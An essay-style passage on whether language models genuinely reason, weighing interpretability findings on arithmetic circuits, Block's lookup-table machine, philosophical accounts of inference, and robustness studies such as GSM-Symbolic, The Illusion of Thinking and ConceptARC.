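It is harder than it sounds to show that nothing in a network carries out a given step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a criterion. It considers a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. If one pair is a diamond and a square and the other is a smiling face and a frowning one, both are mismatched, so the answer is yes. One algorithm for this task compares the pictures within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

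A network carries out this algorithm, on their account, if its internal states can be translated into the algorithm's steps in such a way that changes match as well. Roughly,

translation of (network run after a change) = algorithm run after the corresponding change

For example, a researcher might leave the pictures unchanged but switch the network's state for the second comparison from "different" to "same". The algorithm would then answer no. If the network also answers no, and its answers match the algorithm's after all other changes of this kind, the network carries out the algorithm. In an earlier study, Geiger and other researchers found that a trained network passed this test. Particular combinations of neuron activations corresponded to the comparisons, but no group of individual neurons did.

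The criterion is easy to satisfy if any translation is allowed, however contrived. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in that case, a large enough network that solves a task counts as carrying out every algorithm for it, provided that its layers preserve nearly all their information. Someone could therefore, in principle, find the school method in any such network that subtracts correctly. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of carrying out an algorithm, but they deny that it gives a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. If a child really compares the comparisons, for example, the child should also succeed when arrows that point up or down replace the faces. So it seems reasonable to count a step as present only if a fairly simple translation reveals it and still works on new problems.

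### Testing the conditions on "226 – 68"

Llama3-8B answers "226 – 68 =" with 158, and the circuit behind the answer gives different results on each condition.

Nothing outside the network supplies the answer, 158. The prompt doesn't contain it, and nobody signals it to the network. The people who wrote the training text did many subtractions, but the network's rules are too general to be copies of their answers.

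Whether a step is missing depends on what we claim the model did. The school method requires borrowing twice here, because 8 is more than 6 and then, after the first borrowing, 6 is more than 1. None of the rule types that Nikankin and colleagues identified involves borrowing, so their account is good evidence against the claim that the model used the school method. A more modest claim is that the model found the approximate size of the difference and its last digit and combined them. The network has neurons that could do each part. To check whether they do, researchers could transplant all the size-related signals from another problem, such as "341 – 70 =", and leave the rest of the computation alone. If the modest claim is right, the answer should move close to 271 but still end in 8, as 268 does. Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons individually and switched off groups of them, which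 shows that the neurons matter but tests less directly how their contributions combine.

The rules mostly depend on the right things, namely size, remainders and digits. But every problem had the same bare form, so the evidence doesn't show whether the answer would change if someone put the same numbers in a story about apples. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, see this as a general limit on what researchers can learn by looking inside a model. Their example is telling belief from acceptance. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and either state would guide what she says in court. The difference appears when the setting, the stakes or the evidence changes. Similarly, a circuit's behaviour on bare sums fits both a general grasp of subtraction and a much narrower skill.

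The remaining question is whether the process is of the right kind. Further measurement of this circuit cannot answer it, because the answer depends on what "reasoning" requires.

### Which explanation is better

Even if the two explanations compete, the debunker still has to show that heuristics explain the answers better. The usual argument is parsimony, since an account that mentions only the mechanism doesn't need an extra mental process. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It multiplies matrices" is parsimonious, but it fits any output after the fact, much as "matter in motion" fits everything people do. "It can work out what others believe" is riskier and more useful because it predicts success on untried tasks.

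This is a good reply to "it multiplies matrices", but heuristics can be informative too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how small open models add three-digit numbers without written working. Two of the models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, write the total one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before writing the tens and units. The researchers propose that the models look only one column ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the total starts with 4. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and whether there is a carry depends on the units. The heuristic doesn't include the units, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

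The three descriptions below make different predictions about the first digit of a total:

| Description | 147 + 293 (= 440) | 256 + 142 (= 398) | 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 (= 901) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplies matrices | None | None | None |
| It adds | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| It adds, looking one column ahead | 4 | 3 or 4 | 8 or 9 |

The middle sum, 256 + 142, is the most revealing. A child would find it easy because it involves no carrying, but its tens digits add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. Gemma and Mistral did well on three sets but struggled with the two in which the tens digits add up to 9, including the set of sums like this one. Nobody would have predicted this pattern of errors from the descriptions "it adds" or "it multiplies matrices".

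The overall success rates fit the heuristic less exactly than the pattern of errors does, so they are weaker evidence for it. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1–98.0% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6–97.5% for Mistral. But they treat the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. If the digits are random, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, and for those the heuristic has to guess and is right half the time, so the expected rate is 95%. Gemma does somewhat better, which suggests that it sometimes takes the units into account.

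The heuristic is also compatible with some psychological descriptions. A teacher who said of a pupil, "She adds from the left and only looks one column ahead", would be describing how the pupil thinks. The procedure is ordinary addition with an estimate in place of the true carry. The heuristic displaces the claim that these models take account of every column, but it doesn't show that they are doing something other than adding.

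Describing a model in terms of a task's proper steps can also be informative. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a model's answers would be right. In one of their five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two limits. The solution has two intermediate steps, checking the price against the lower limit and against the upper limit. The researchers used familiar questions to find where the network represents such steps. Then they gave the model unfamiliar versions, for example with prices in lira instead of dollars, and copied its internal values for those steps into its processing of questions it had already answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar question, they predicted that this answer was right.

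Huang and colleagues found that checking whether a network is still taking the steps a task requires helps to predict whether it will succeed in new conditions. Their method worked better than relying on the model's confidence or on programs trained to recognise correct answers from its internal numbers. On a standard measure of how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. They did not compare it with a detailed list of heuristics, however, so the result doesn't show which would predict better.

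A heuristic explanation has an advantage only if it names the heuristics. Saying that heuristics of some kind produced OpenAI's geometry proof doesn't help us predict any particular success or error, and is about as uninformative as saying that matrix multiplication produced it. Grzankowski and colleagues' reply applies in full to an explanation that leaves the heuristics unnamed.

### People who add by rules of thumb

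If heuristics displace reasoning, the argument seems to debunk people too, since they remember that 7 + 8 is 15 and estimate that 48 + 33 is about 80. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that people sometimes reason with learned shortcuts whose principles they don't fully grasp, and suggests that language models have learned to do so as well. The debunker's best answer is that people can do more than apply rules of thumb. Someone who doubts a rough total can go back and carry the 1, then accurately describe the method they used. Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not match its circuit, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) treats it as an imitation of schoolbook explanations. This answer protects human reasoning, but it shifts the dispute from the heuristics to the other abilities that accompany them. A person's quick estimate is no more reasoned than the model's, and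 a model that can write out the carrying and use it to correct a wrong total can also do more than apply heuristics.

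## What a process must be like to count as reasoning

The circuit that subtracts 68 from 226 gets no outside help, and its answers depend mostly on the right features of the numbers. A debunker can still object that this kind of process isn't reasoning, but the objection needs a definition of reasoning that excludes heuristics. Philosophers looking for such a definition often start with an imaginary machine that never says anything foolish, yet that hardly anyone would say thinks.

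### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some philosophers and computer scientists came to think that intelligence is just the ability to pass such a test. Ned Block set out to refute this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), but first he strengthened it. Because judges can be gullible, as the success of ELIZA showed, he replaced the judge's opinion with a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

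A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep that party consistent, they might write its lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores all these conversations. When a user types sentence A, it searches for the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the user answers with C, it searches for the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way and does nothing else.

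Such a machine could make jokes and discuss philosophy, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book.

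The example persuades many people that the inner process matters, because they find no fault with the machine's replies and stop thinking it intelligent only when they learn how it produces them. This supports the debunker's practice of looking inside a model, but the example shows only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent. Block rejects the claim that only a process like ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work on different engineering principles, and he says that calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

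It is harder to say why searching a list of stored conversations is the wrong kind of process. Block says that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he doesn't try to define it further. We can't explain the problem just by saying that the programmers did all the thinking, because, as Block points out, the stored conversations could conceivably come into existence without programmers. Nobody would then have thought of the machine's replies, and it would still only be searching a list. A definition of reasoning has to explain why searching a list isn't enough.

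### Why a language model cannot be that machine

The list of conversations that Block's machine needs would be impossibly long. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute. That is fair, but it also means that we can learn little from his machine about any system that people could build.

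A language model has a fixed number of weights, about 8 billion in Llama3-8B. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has only a million entries, so Llama3-8B might have room for it. A table of every sum of two ten-digit numbers has about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, ten billion times the number of weights. A model that reliably adds new ten-digit numbers therefore can't be looking up the answers. Millière and Buckner make the same point about text. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text.

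A model that can't store everything has to find something shorter than the full list, but that could be a bag of heuristics, since one rule can cover thousands of sums. Block anticipated something like this. He suggests that a hybrid machine could imitate an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, by using a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He thinks such tricks could save a great deal of memory without making the machine any smarter.

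ELIZA's tricks were shortcuts. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program detected the word "father" and replied with a question like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It would have given the same reply to "My father is afraid of nobody". By contrast, the neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to the size and last digit of a result respond to properties that make the answer correct. Block's verdict on a hybrid machine full of ELIZA's tricks therefore doesn't automatically extend to the arithmetic circuit.

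### What different accounts require

To defend the displacement premise, a debunker needs a definition of reasoning that includes people but excludes both the arithmetic circuit and pocket calculators, which hardly anyone credits with reasoning. The hardest human case to include is quick mental arithmetic. Suppose Ines hears "48 + 33" in a shop, combines the rough total with the final digit and says "81". Most of us would say she worked it out.

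On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do, given what it believes and wants. Applied to reasoning, this suggests that a system reasons if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it works things out. We can predict most of Llama3-8B's answers to short sums this way, by doing the sums ourselves. On this view, heuristics found inside the model would count against saying that it reasons only if they caused so many errors that the assumption stopped being useful.

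But the same assumption predicts a calculator's answers even better. Someone who holds this view could require predictive success across many kinds of situation. That would exclude the calculator but not Block's machine, which replies sensibly on every topic. Millière and Buckner also describe a bolder argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. People say, and mean literally, that chatbots answer questions. Cappelen and Dever hold that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so our reason for saying that a chatbot answers is also a reason to credit it with them. But people also say that calculators give answers, and few would credit a calculator with intentions.

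Requiring a general rule does exclude Block's machine. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from computations that follow the same procedure whatever the contents are. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is performing the first kind. Inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P" is an example of the second, since the same rule applies to statements about cats and about taxes. Block's machine has a separate entry for each conversation, so none of its replies comes from a general rule about what to say.

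This account suits the debunker best, because what researchers find inside a model can decide whether it reasons. The arithmetic circuit counts as reasoning if its neurons together carry out one procedure that finds the size and remainders of the result for any pair of numbers, but not if it is a list of separate rules about particular ranges and digits. The evidence on addition partly supports the single procedure, so the debunker can't assume the circuit is only a list of rules. Networks can also learn rules that are clearly general. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which a network learned to follow chains of assignments in short computer programs, where one variable takes its value from another. Early in training it relied on shallow heuristics, but it ended with a procedure that worked for any variables and values.

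Following a general rule isn't enough to count as reasoning, however. The copying circuit known as an induction head works on random tokens as well as on names, and nobody would call that inference. A calculator's rule for addition is also fully general. Block describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what the philosopher would type. The laws it applies could hardly be more general, but he doesn't think the computer is doing philosophy.

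Paul Boghossian's taking condition is much more demanding. In 2014 he proposed that thinkers infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason. A calculator doesn't take anything to support anything, and neither does Block's machine. It is unclear what in the arithmetic circuit could count as taking the digits of 226 and 68 to support 158.

The condition has a well-known difficulty, which goes back to a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Getting from the premises and this belief to the conclusion is then another inference, which needs another act of taking, and so on. Taking must therefore be something less than a further belief, and it is hard to say what. Millière and Buckner report that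 many philosophers and cognitive scientists think such accounts intellectualise reasoning too much, because they exclude people's unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. Ines probably had no thought about support before she said "81", so she meets the condition only if it is enough that she would defend her answer when asked.

It is also hard to test a model for the attitudes that the taking condition seems to require. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested programs trained to detect, from a model's internal numbers, whether the model treats a statement as true. On negations of the same statements, the programs did worse than chance. The programs had probably learned to detect some feature that accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

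Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in something like a language, with parts that combine by rules. This would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. In 1988, he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either cannot explain such abilities or explains them only by implementing a system of symbols. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum later drew on similar ideas to define an inference as a transition between sentence-like representations that follows a logical rule, one whose purpose is to preserve truth.

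The arithmetic circuit probably fails to meet this definition. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, and researchers have found representations of its size and remainders but nothing like a row of three digits. Other parts of language models look more structured. In one study, models attached the same abstract label to a thing and to its property, which let them keep track of which property belonged to which thing. But requiring structure gives the wrong result for the other cases. A calculator stores a number as a row of digits and operates on them in order, while Ines's feeling that the total is about 80 may have no parts.

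Fodor's defenders can reply that the calculator's digits mean nothing to the calculator, which adds a condition about meaning to the one about structure. Millière and Buckner describe a widely held theory on which an internal state represents a thing if its function is to carry information about that thing. A state can get such a function from evolution, learning or, in some machines, the designer's intentions. By that standard a calculator's digits can represent numbers, and so can the states of a trained network.

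Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote the survey, has defended a much less demanding account so that animals can count as reasoning. On his view, inference doesn't need sentences or rules of logic. It can consist of sorting situations by similarity, using rich representations such as mental maps and heuristics that work well in the thinker's environment. *The Mimicry Trap*, by the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, describes a bumblebee experiment that illustrates the kind of ability this account is meant to cover. The bees watched a demonstrator roll a distant ball to a target for a sugar reward. Alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead, so they hadn't just copied what they saw.

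On this account, relying on heuristics is one way of reasoning, and the displacement premise is false. Millière and Buckner say that a language model reasons in this minimal sense only if its processing follows procedures that generalise and respond to the structure of the problem, instead of activating memorised pairs of questions and answers. The circuit seems to meet this standard for addition, but it is doubtful that it does for division, where the evidence for a common method is much weaker. The standard still excludes Block's machine, and also the calculator if sorting by similarity is necessary, though a critic may think it is too low.

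The table gives the verdict of each account on the four cases. The lookup table is Block's machine.

| What reasoning requires | Arithmetic circuit | Lookup table | Pocket calculator | Ines adding quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An observer can predict it as a reasoner | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for sums | Yes |
| A general rule | Yes if it is one method, no if it is a list of rules | No | Yes | Yes |
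| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No | No | No | Only if readiness to defend the answer is enough |
| Sentence-like representations and logical rules | Probably not | No | Yes, if rows of digits and rules of arithmetic count | Unclear |
| Lean inference from similarity and heuristics | Yes for addition, doubtful for division | No | No, if similarity is necessary | Yes |

Only a lenient version of the taking condition gives debunkers the verdicts they want, which are that Ines reasons and that the circuit and the calculator don't. But it would exclude the circuit however the circuit worked. A network that followed the school method exactly, carrying every 1, would not thereby take its premises to support anything. Debunkers who rely on this condition therefore don't need the mechanism premise, and the findings about heuristics add nothing to their case. Their argument depends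 on the claim that models have no attitudes such as beliefs, which they would have to defend separately. If they instead require the process to follow a general rule, the findings about heuristics do matter, but they have to accept that a calculator meets this requirement or add another that it fails.

### Three kinds of understanding and a mix of mechanisms

Each of these accounts leads to a single verdict, but a model may contain processes of very different quality. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz therefore sort mechanisms into three tiers of understanding, which they take to be a grasp of how things connect.

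Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it wrote that it was the bridge, so the pattern influences what the model writes.

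Understanding the state of the world involves connecting concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve tracking facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with a board on which one move may flip several discs.

Principled understanding replaces a list of facts with the rule behind them. The main example is a small network that learned to add on a loop of 113 numbers, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. It soon got every training example right but nearly all new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right too. The researchers had penalised large weights during training, which favours compact solutions. By switching off parts of the network at different stages, they found that it first memorised the examples, then built a general circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed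 most of what it had memorised.

The general circuit works like the clocks in the account of ordinary addition. It uses five circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores highly on all of them. Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding because the circuit relies on a geometric fact and gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

The example also shows how hard it is to separate the top tier from a bag of heuristics. The circuit combines several signals, each too imprecise to give the answer alone, just as the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B do. Beckmann and Queloz cite the studies of ordinary addition twice, once as evidence that real language models contain general circuits and once as an example of a "bag of tricks". Both uses are defensible because addition fits both descriptions, so we can't use the tiers to decide whether this circuit reasons.

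Their main worry is how the mechanisms work together. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model acquires, and many of them run at once. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of "basketball" in particular. These two processes help each other, but others compete. Researchers have found a circuit that handles syllogisms by their form alone. Mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can outweigh it, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

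Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formal circuit is right about every syllogism, and that the plausibility mechanism overrules it in half of the cases where they disagree. If they agree on 950 of 1,000 test questions, the model gets 975 right. On a test made up entirely of questions where they disagree, it gets only half right, no better than guessing. Researchers who saw only the first score, or who found the formal circuit and looked no further, would miss the problem. This is why Beckmann and Queloz think that finding some principled mechanisms in a model doesn't justify trusting it as we trust a mind with a few unifying principles.

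Language models' tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions is a good reason to be careful with their answers, but a weaker reason to deny that they reason. Psychologists showed in 1983 that people are also more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable. In a 2024 study, language models made similar errors and tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. People who sometimes let prejudice override logic still reason when they follow the logic.

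There is also evidence that a model's more general mechanisms can work without much of what it has memorised. Jack Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter a little for many inputs from weights that matter a lot for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the models became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in the prompt.

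### Unhuman methods

Beckmann and Queloz find these mixtures alien, but that is not a further mark against a model. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating it as one, a tendency they call mechanistic chauvinism. Whether a method is general depends on which problems it solves. Adding angles on circles is nothing like the method taught in school, but in the small network it works for every pair of numbers. Looking only one column ahead for a carry is not general, and would not be even if people did it too.

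Gilestro proposes a way to tell principled objections from chauvinism. He asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, to state it as a test that someone could run, and to accept the same test for humans and animals. He treats objections to how a system gets its answers as a warning sign of chauvinism, but grants that any one of them may be sound, as the objection to Block's machine obviously is. Requiring a general rule does reasonably well by Gilestro's standards, because researchers can check for one by changing a network's internal states and giving it new problems. The taking condition does badly until someone explains how to detect taking.

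Some writers do not require reasoning to involve a special inner process. Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, argue that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". They define it as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They point out that children often learn to reason by imitating others before they grasp any principles, and that few adults reason like Newton. They admit that models are brittle and lack common sense, but think that models still reason in a limited way.

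Block's machine is a problem for this view. If reasoning is purely a matter of behaviour, the machine reasons. Kempt and Lavie could answer that it doesn't solve problems by its own capacity, but that answer relies on how the machine produces its replies. Their definition still makes it hard to exclude models for using heuristics, because a model's heuristics seem to be as much its own as Ines's are hers.

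Højer, by contrast, surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most of them involve thinking about something logically and systematically. He argues that language models don't do this, because nothing in their training forces them to be consistent. He would prefer researchers to say "inference" instead of "reasoning", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, which is close to prediction. The philosophers above use "inference" differently, to mean drawing a conclusion from premises.

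One definition in Højer's survey creates a difficulty for him because it recognises informal reasoning, "a less structured approach that relies on intuition, experience, and common sense". Heuristics learned from a very large number of examples may fit that description. Højer concludes from the variety of definitions that nobody is clear about what "reasoning" means. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but not to choose the strictest definition and apply it only to models.

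### Reasoning in the written steps

Reasoning might also take place in the text that a model writes before it answers, instead of within a single forward pass. Written steps are sentences with parts, a model can apply general rules to them, and each step can become a premise for the next, so they meet the more demanding accounts far better than the arithmetic circuit does. It would not matter much that heuristics produce each step. Someone doing long multiplication on paper recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 without deriving it, and the reasoning lies in how the steps fit together. But the written steps count as reasoning only if they lead to the answer. In a person's written proof, each line helps produce the next. The experiments with wrong steps and strings of dots showed that this isn't always true of models, and Millière and Buckner add that some models do better after training on invalid or nonsensical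 steps. Højer complains that researchers now use "reasoning" for a format of output and not for a logical process. Researchers can check a particular case by changing a carried 1 to a 2 in the model's working and letting the model continue. If the final total changes to match, the model was using what it wrote.

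## From the tasks examined to the model as a whole

Showing that a model answers short sums with heuristics, and that this isn't reasoning, shows only that the model doesn't reason when it does short sums. To conclude that the model doesn't reason, a debunker also needs the scope premise, that what holds on the tasks examined holds for the model in general. Circuit tracing can't support this premise alone, because researchers have traced circuits for only a few simple tasks, mostly in small open models. Sceptics therefore often turn to behavioural tests, in which they lengthen a problem, or change it in a way that shouldn't matter to a reasoner, and see whether the model still solves it.

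### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues call this approach the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

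An argument from mechanism explains how a model produced its correct answers, which requires access to the network. The robustness strategy relies on the model's errors, and anyone can apply it to a commercial system because it requires only the model's answers. But errors alone don't show how the model gets other problems right. A model that fails on a reworded puzzle may have memorised the original, followed a shortcut or misread the new wording.

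Evidence about a mechanism can help show how widely a model uses a heuristic. Once researchers know the heuristic, they can work out which problems a model that uses it will get wrong, and often which wrong answers it will give. If they then find those errors on tasks that played no part in the discovery of the heuristic, that is good evidence that the model uses it there too, which is the kind of support the scope premise needs. If the errors don't appear, the model may use the heuristic only on the task where the researchers found it.

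### A prediction worked out in advance

The two circuits that Chan and colleagues discuss allow a prediction of this sort. One outputs the name that has occurred only once, and the other copies the words that followed that name before. After "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner", the next sentence can affirm or deny either half. The table compares the completion that the two circuits would give with the correct inference, and with the inference of someone who takes "if" to mean "if and only if":

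| Second sentence | Two circuits | Correct inference | "If" taken as "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner |
| Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch | Nothing follows about Ann | Ann had lunch |
| Sam did not make dinner. | Ann had lunch | Ann did not have lunch | Ann did not have lunch |
| Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner | Nothing follows about Sam | Sam did not make dinner |

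Chan and colleagues tested the sentences in the top two rows, where the circuits and the misreading of "if" lead to the same completions, so their results fit both explanations. The completions differ in the bottom two rows. If Sam did not make dinner, the circuits lead to the conclusion that Ann had lunch, which is the opposite of what follows, while someone who misreads "if" still gets the right answer. A model that followed the circuits in all four rows could hardly be a reasoner with an odd idea of "if". If a model got the third row right, it must have some other mechanism that can outweigh the two circuits.

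### Kiwis that were smaller than average

Most tests of robustness compare scores before and after a change without predicting particular errors. The best known from the period before reasoning models became common is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these questions after showing them eight worked examples.

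They also made harder versions with two extra clauses, and versions with a sentence that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer. These are the percentages correct for four of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
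| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most models' scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had got into the training data. Critics objected that the statistical test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, when it is only an estimate from a sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The drops in the last column are much larger, so this objection does little to explain them.

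In one of the questions with an irrelevant sentence, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies for $291 in total, and the irrelevant sentence is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview answered $261.90, which is $291 less 10%.

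A rule like "turn every number in the question into an operation" predicts both wrong answers exactly. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. But a model that always followed this rule would get nearly all of these questions wrong. Since o1-preview got 77% of them right, the rule can be at most one of several influences on its answers.

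A pupil who has learned that every number in a school exercise is there for a reason might also subtract the small kiwis, because they misunderstood what the questioner wanted. Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against explaining the models' errors this way. They showed models eight solved examples in which the solution ignored an irrelevant sentence. Llama3-8B did no better, and one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models did slightly worse. They report this test for only those two small models.

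### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Farajtabar and his colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long written steps, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. They gave the models puzzles about moving disks, checkers or blocks, or getting a group across a river, and made the puzzles harder by adding pieces. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds solved none, though the reasoning models kept solving puzzles up to a larger size. The researchers took this to mean that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limits as ordinary ones.

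Alex Lawsen replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He objects that the tests treat limits on how much a model can write as limits on its reasoning. He adds that some puzzles had no solution, and that a solution's length is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, shows how the length of a solution can lower accuracy. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the same simple procedure works for every N. If a model follows this procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong, it finishes 7 disks (127 moves) without error about 88% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy collapses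 even though it uses the same method for every puzzle. Lawsen suggests letting models give solutions in other forms. A model could, for instance, write a short program that prints the moves, which would test whether it knows the procedure without requiring it to carry out every step.

The reply makes a collapse weaker evidence that a model doesn't reason. But Quanta Magazine's essay mentions evidence that models can fail to apply a procedure reliably even when they have it and enough room to carry it out, which remains a practical problem. Tal Linzen, whose standard for reasoning is the reliable use of an algorithm, has published results similar to Apple's. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks Apple's result exposed what he calls the "inference horizon", the longest series of steps that a model's training lets it follow. He thinks newer models have extended it, though unevenly.

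OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck blames a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. He gave no figures, but he told the magazine that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. Running newer models on the same puzzles would test both men's claims. If slips in execution or a training quirk caused the collapse, the newer models should solve the puzzles at sizes where the old ones scored zero. If training sets a horizon, they should also collapse, but at larger sizes.

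### Right grids and unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer by a rule that nobody intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. They found surface-level shortcuts behind correct answers.

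The team gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as tables of digits, in which each digit from 0 to 9 stood for a colour. They asked the models for the finished grid and for the rule in words. In the setting they examined most closely, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People who were given the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study got 73% right at the first attempt.

The team then classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and choose the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid. Since the numbers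 for the colours are arbitrary, a rule that depends on which number is smaller is a shortcut.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The team could not classify another 19% or so of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's.

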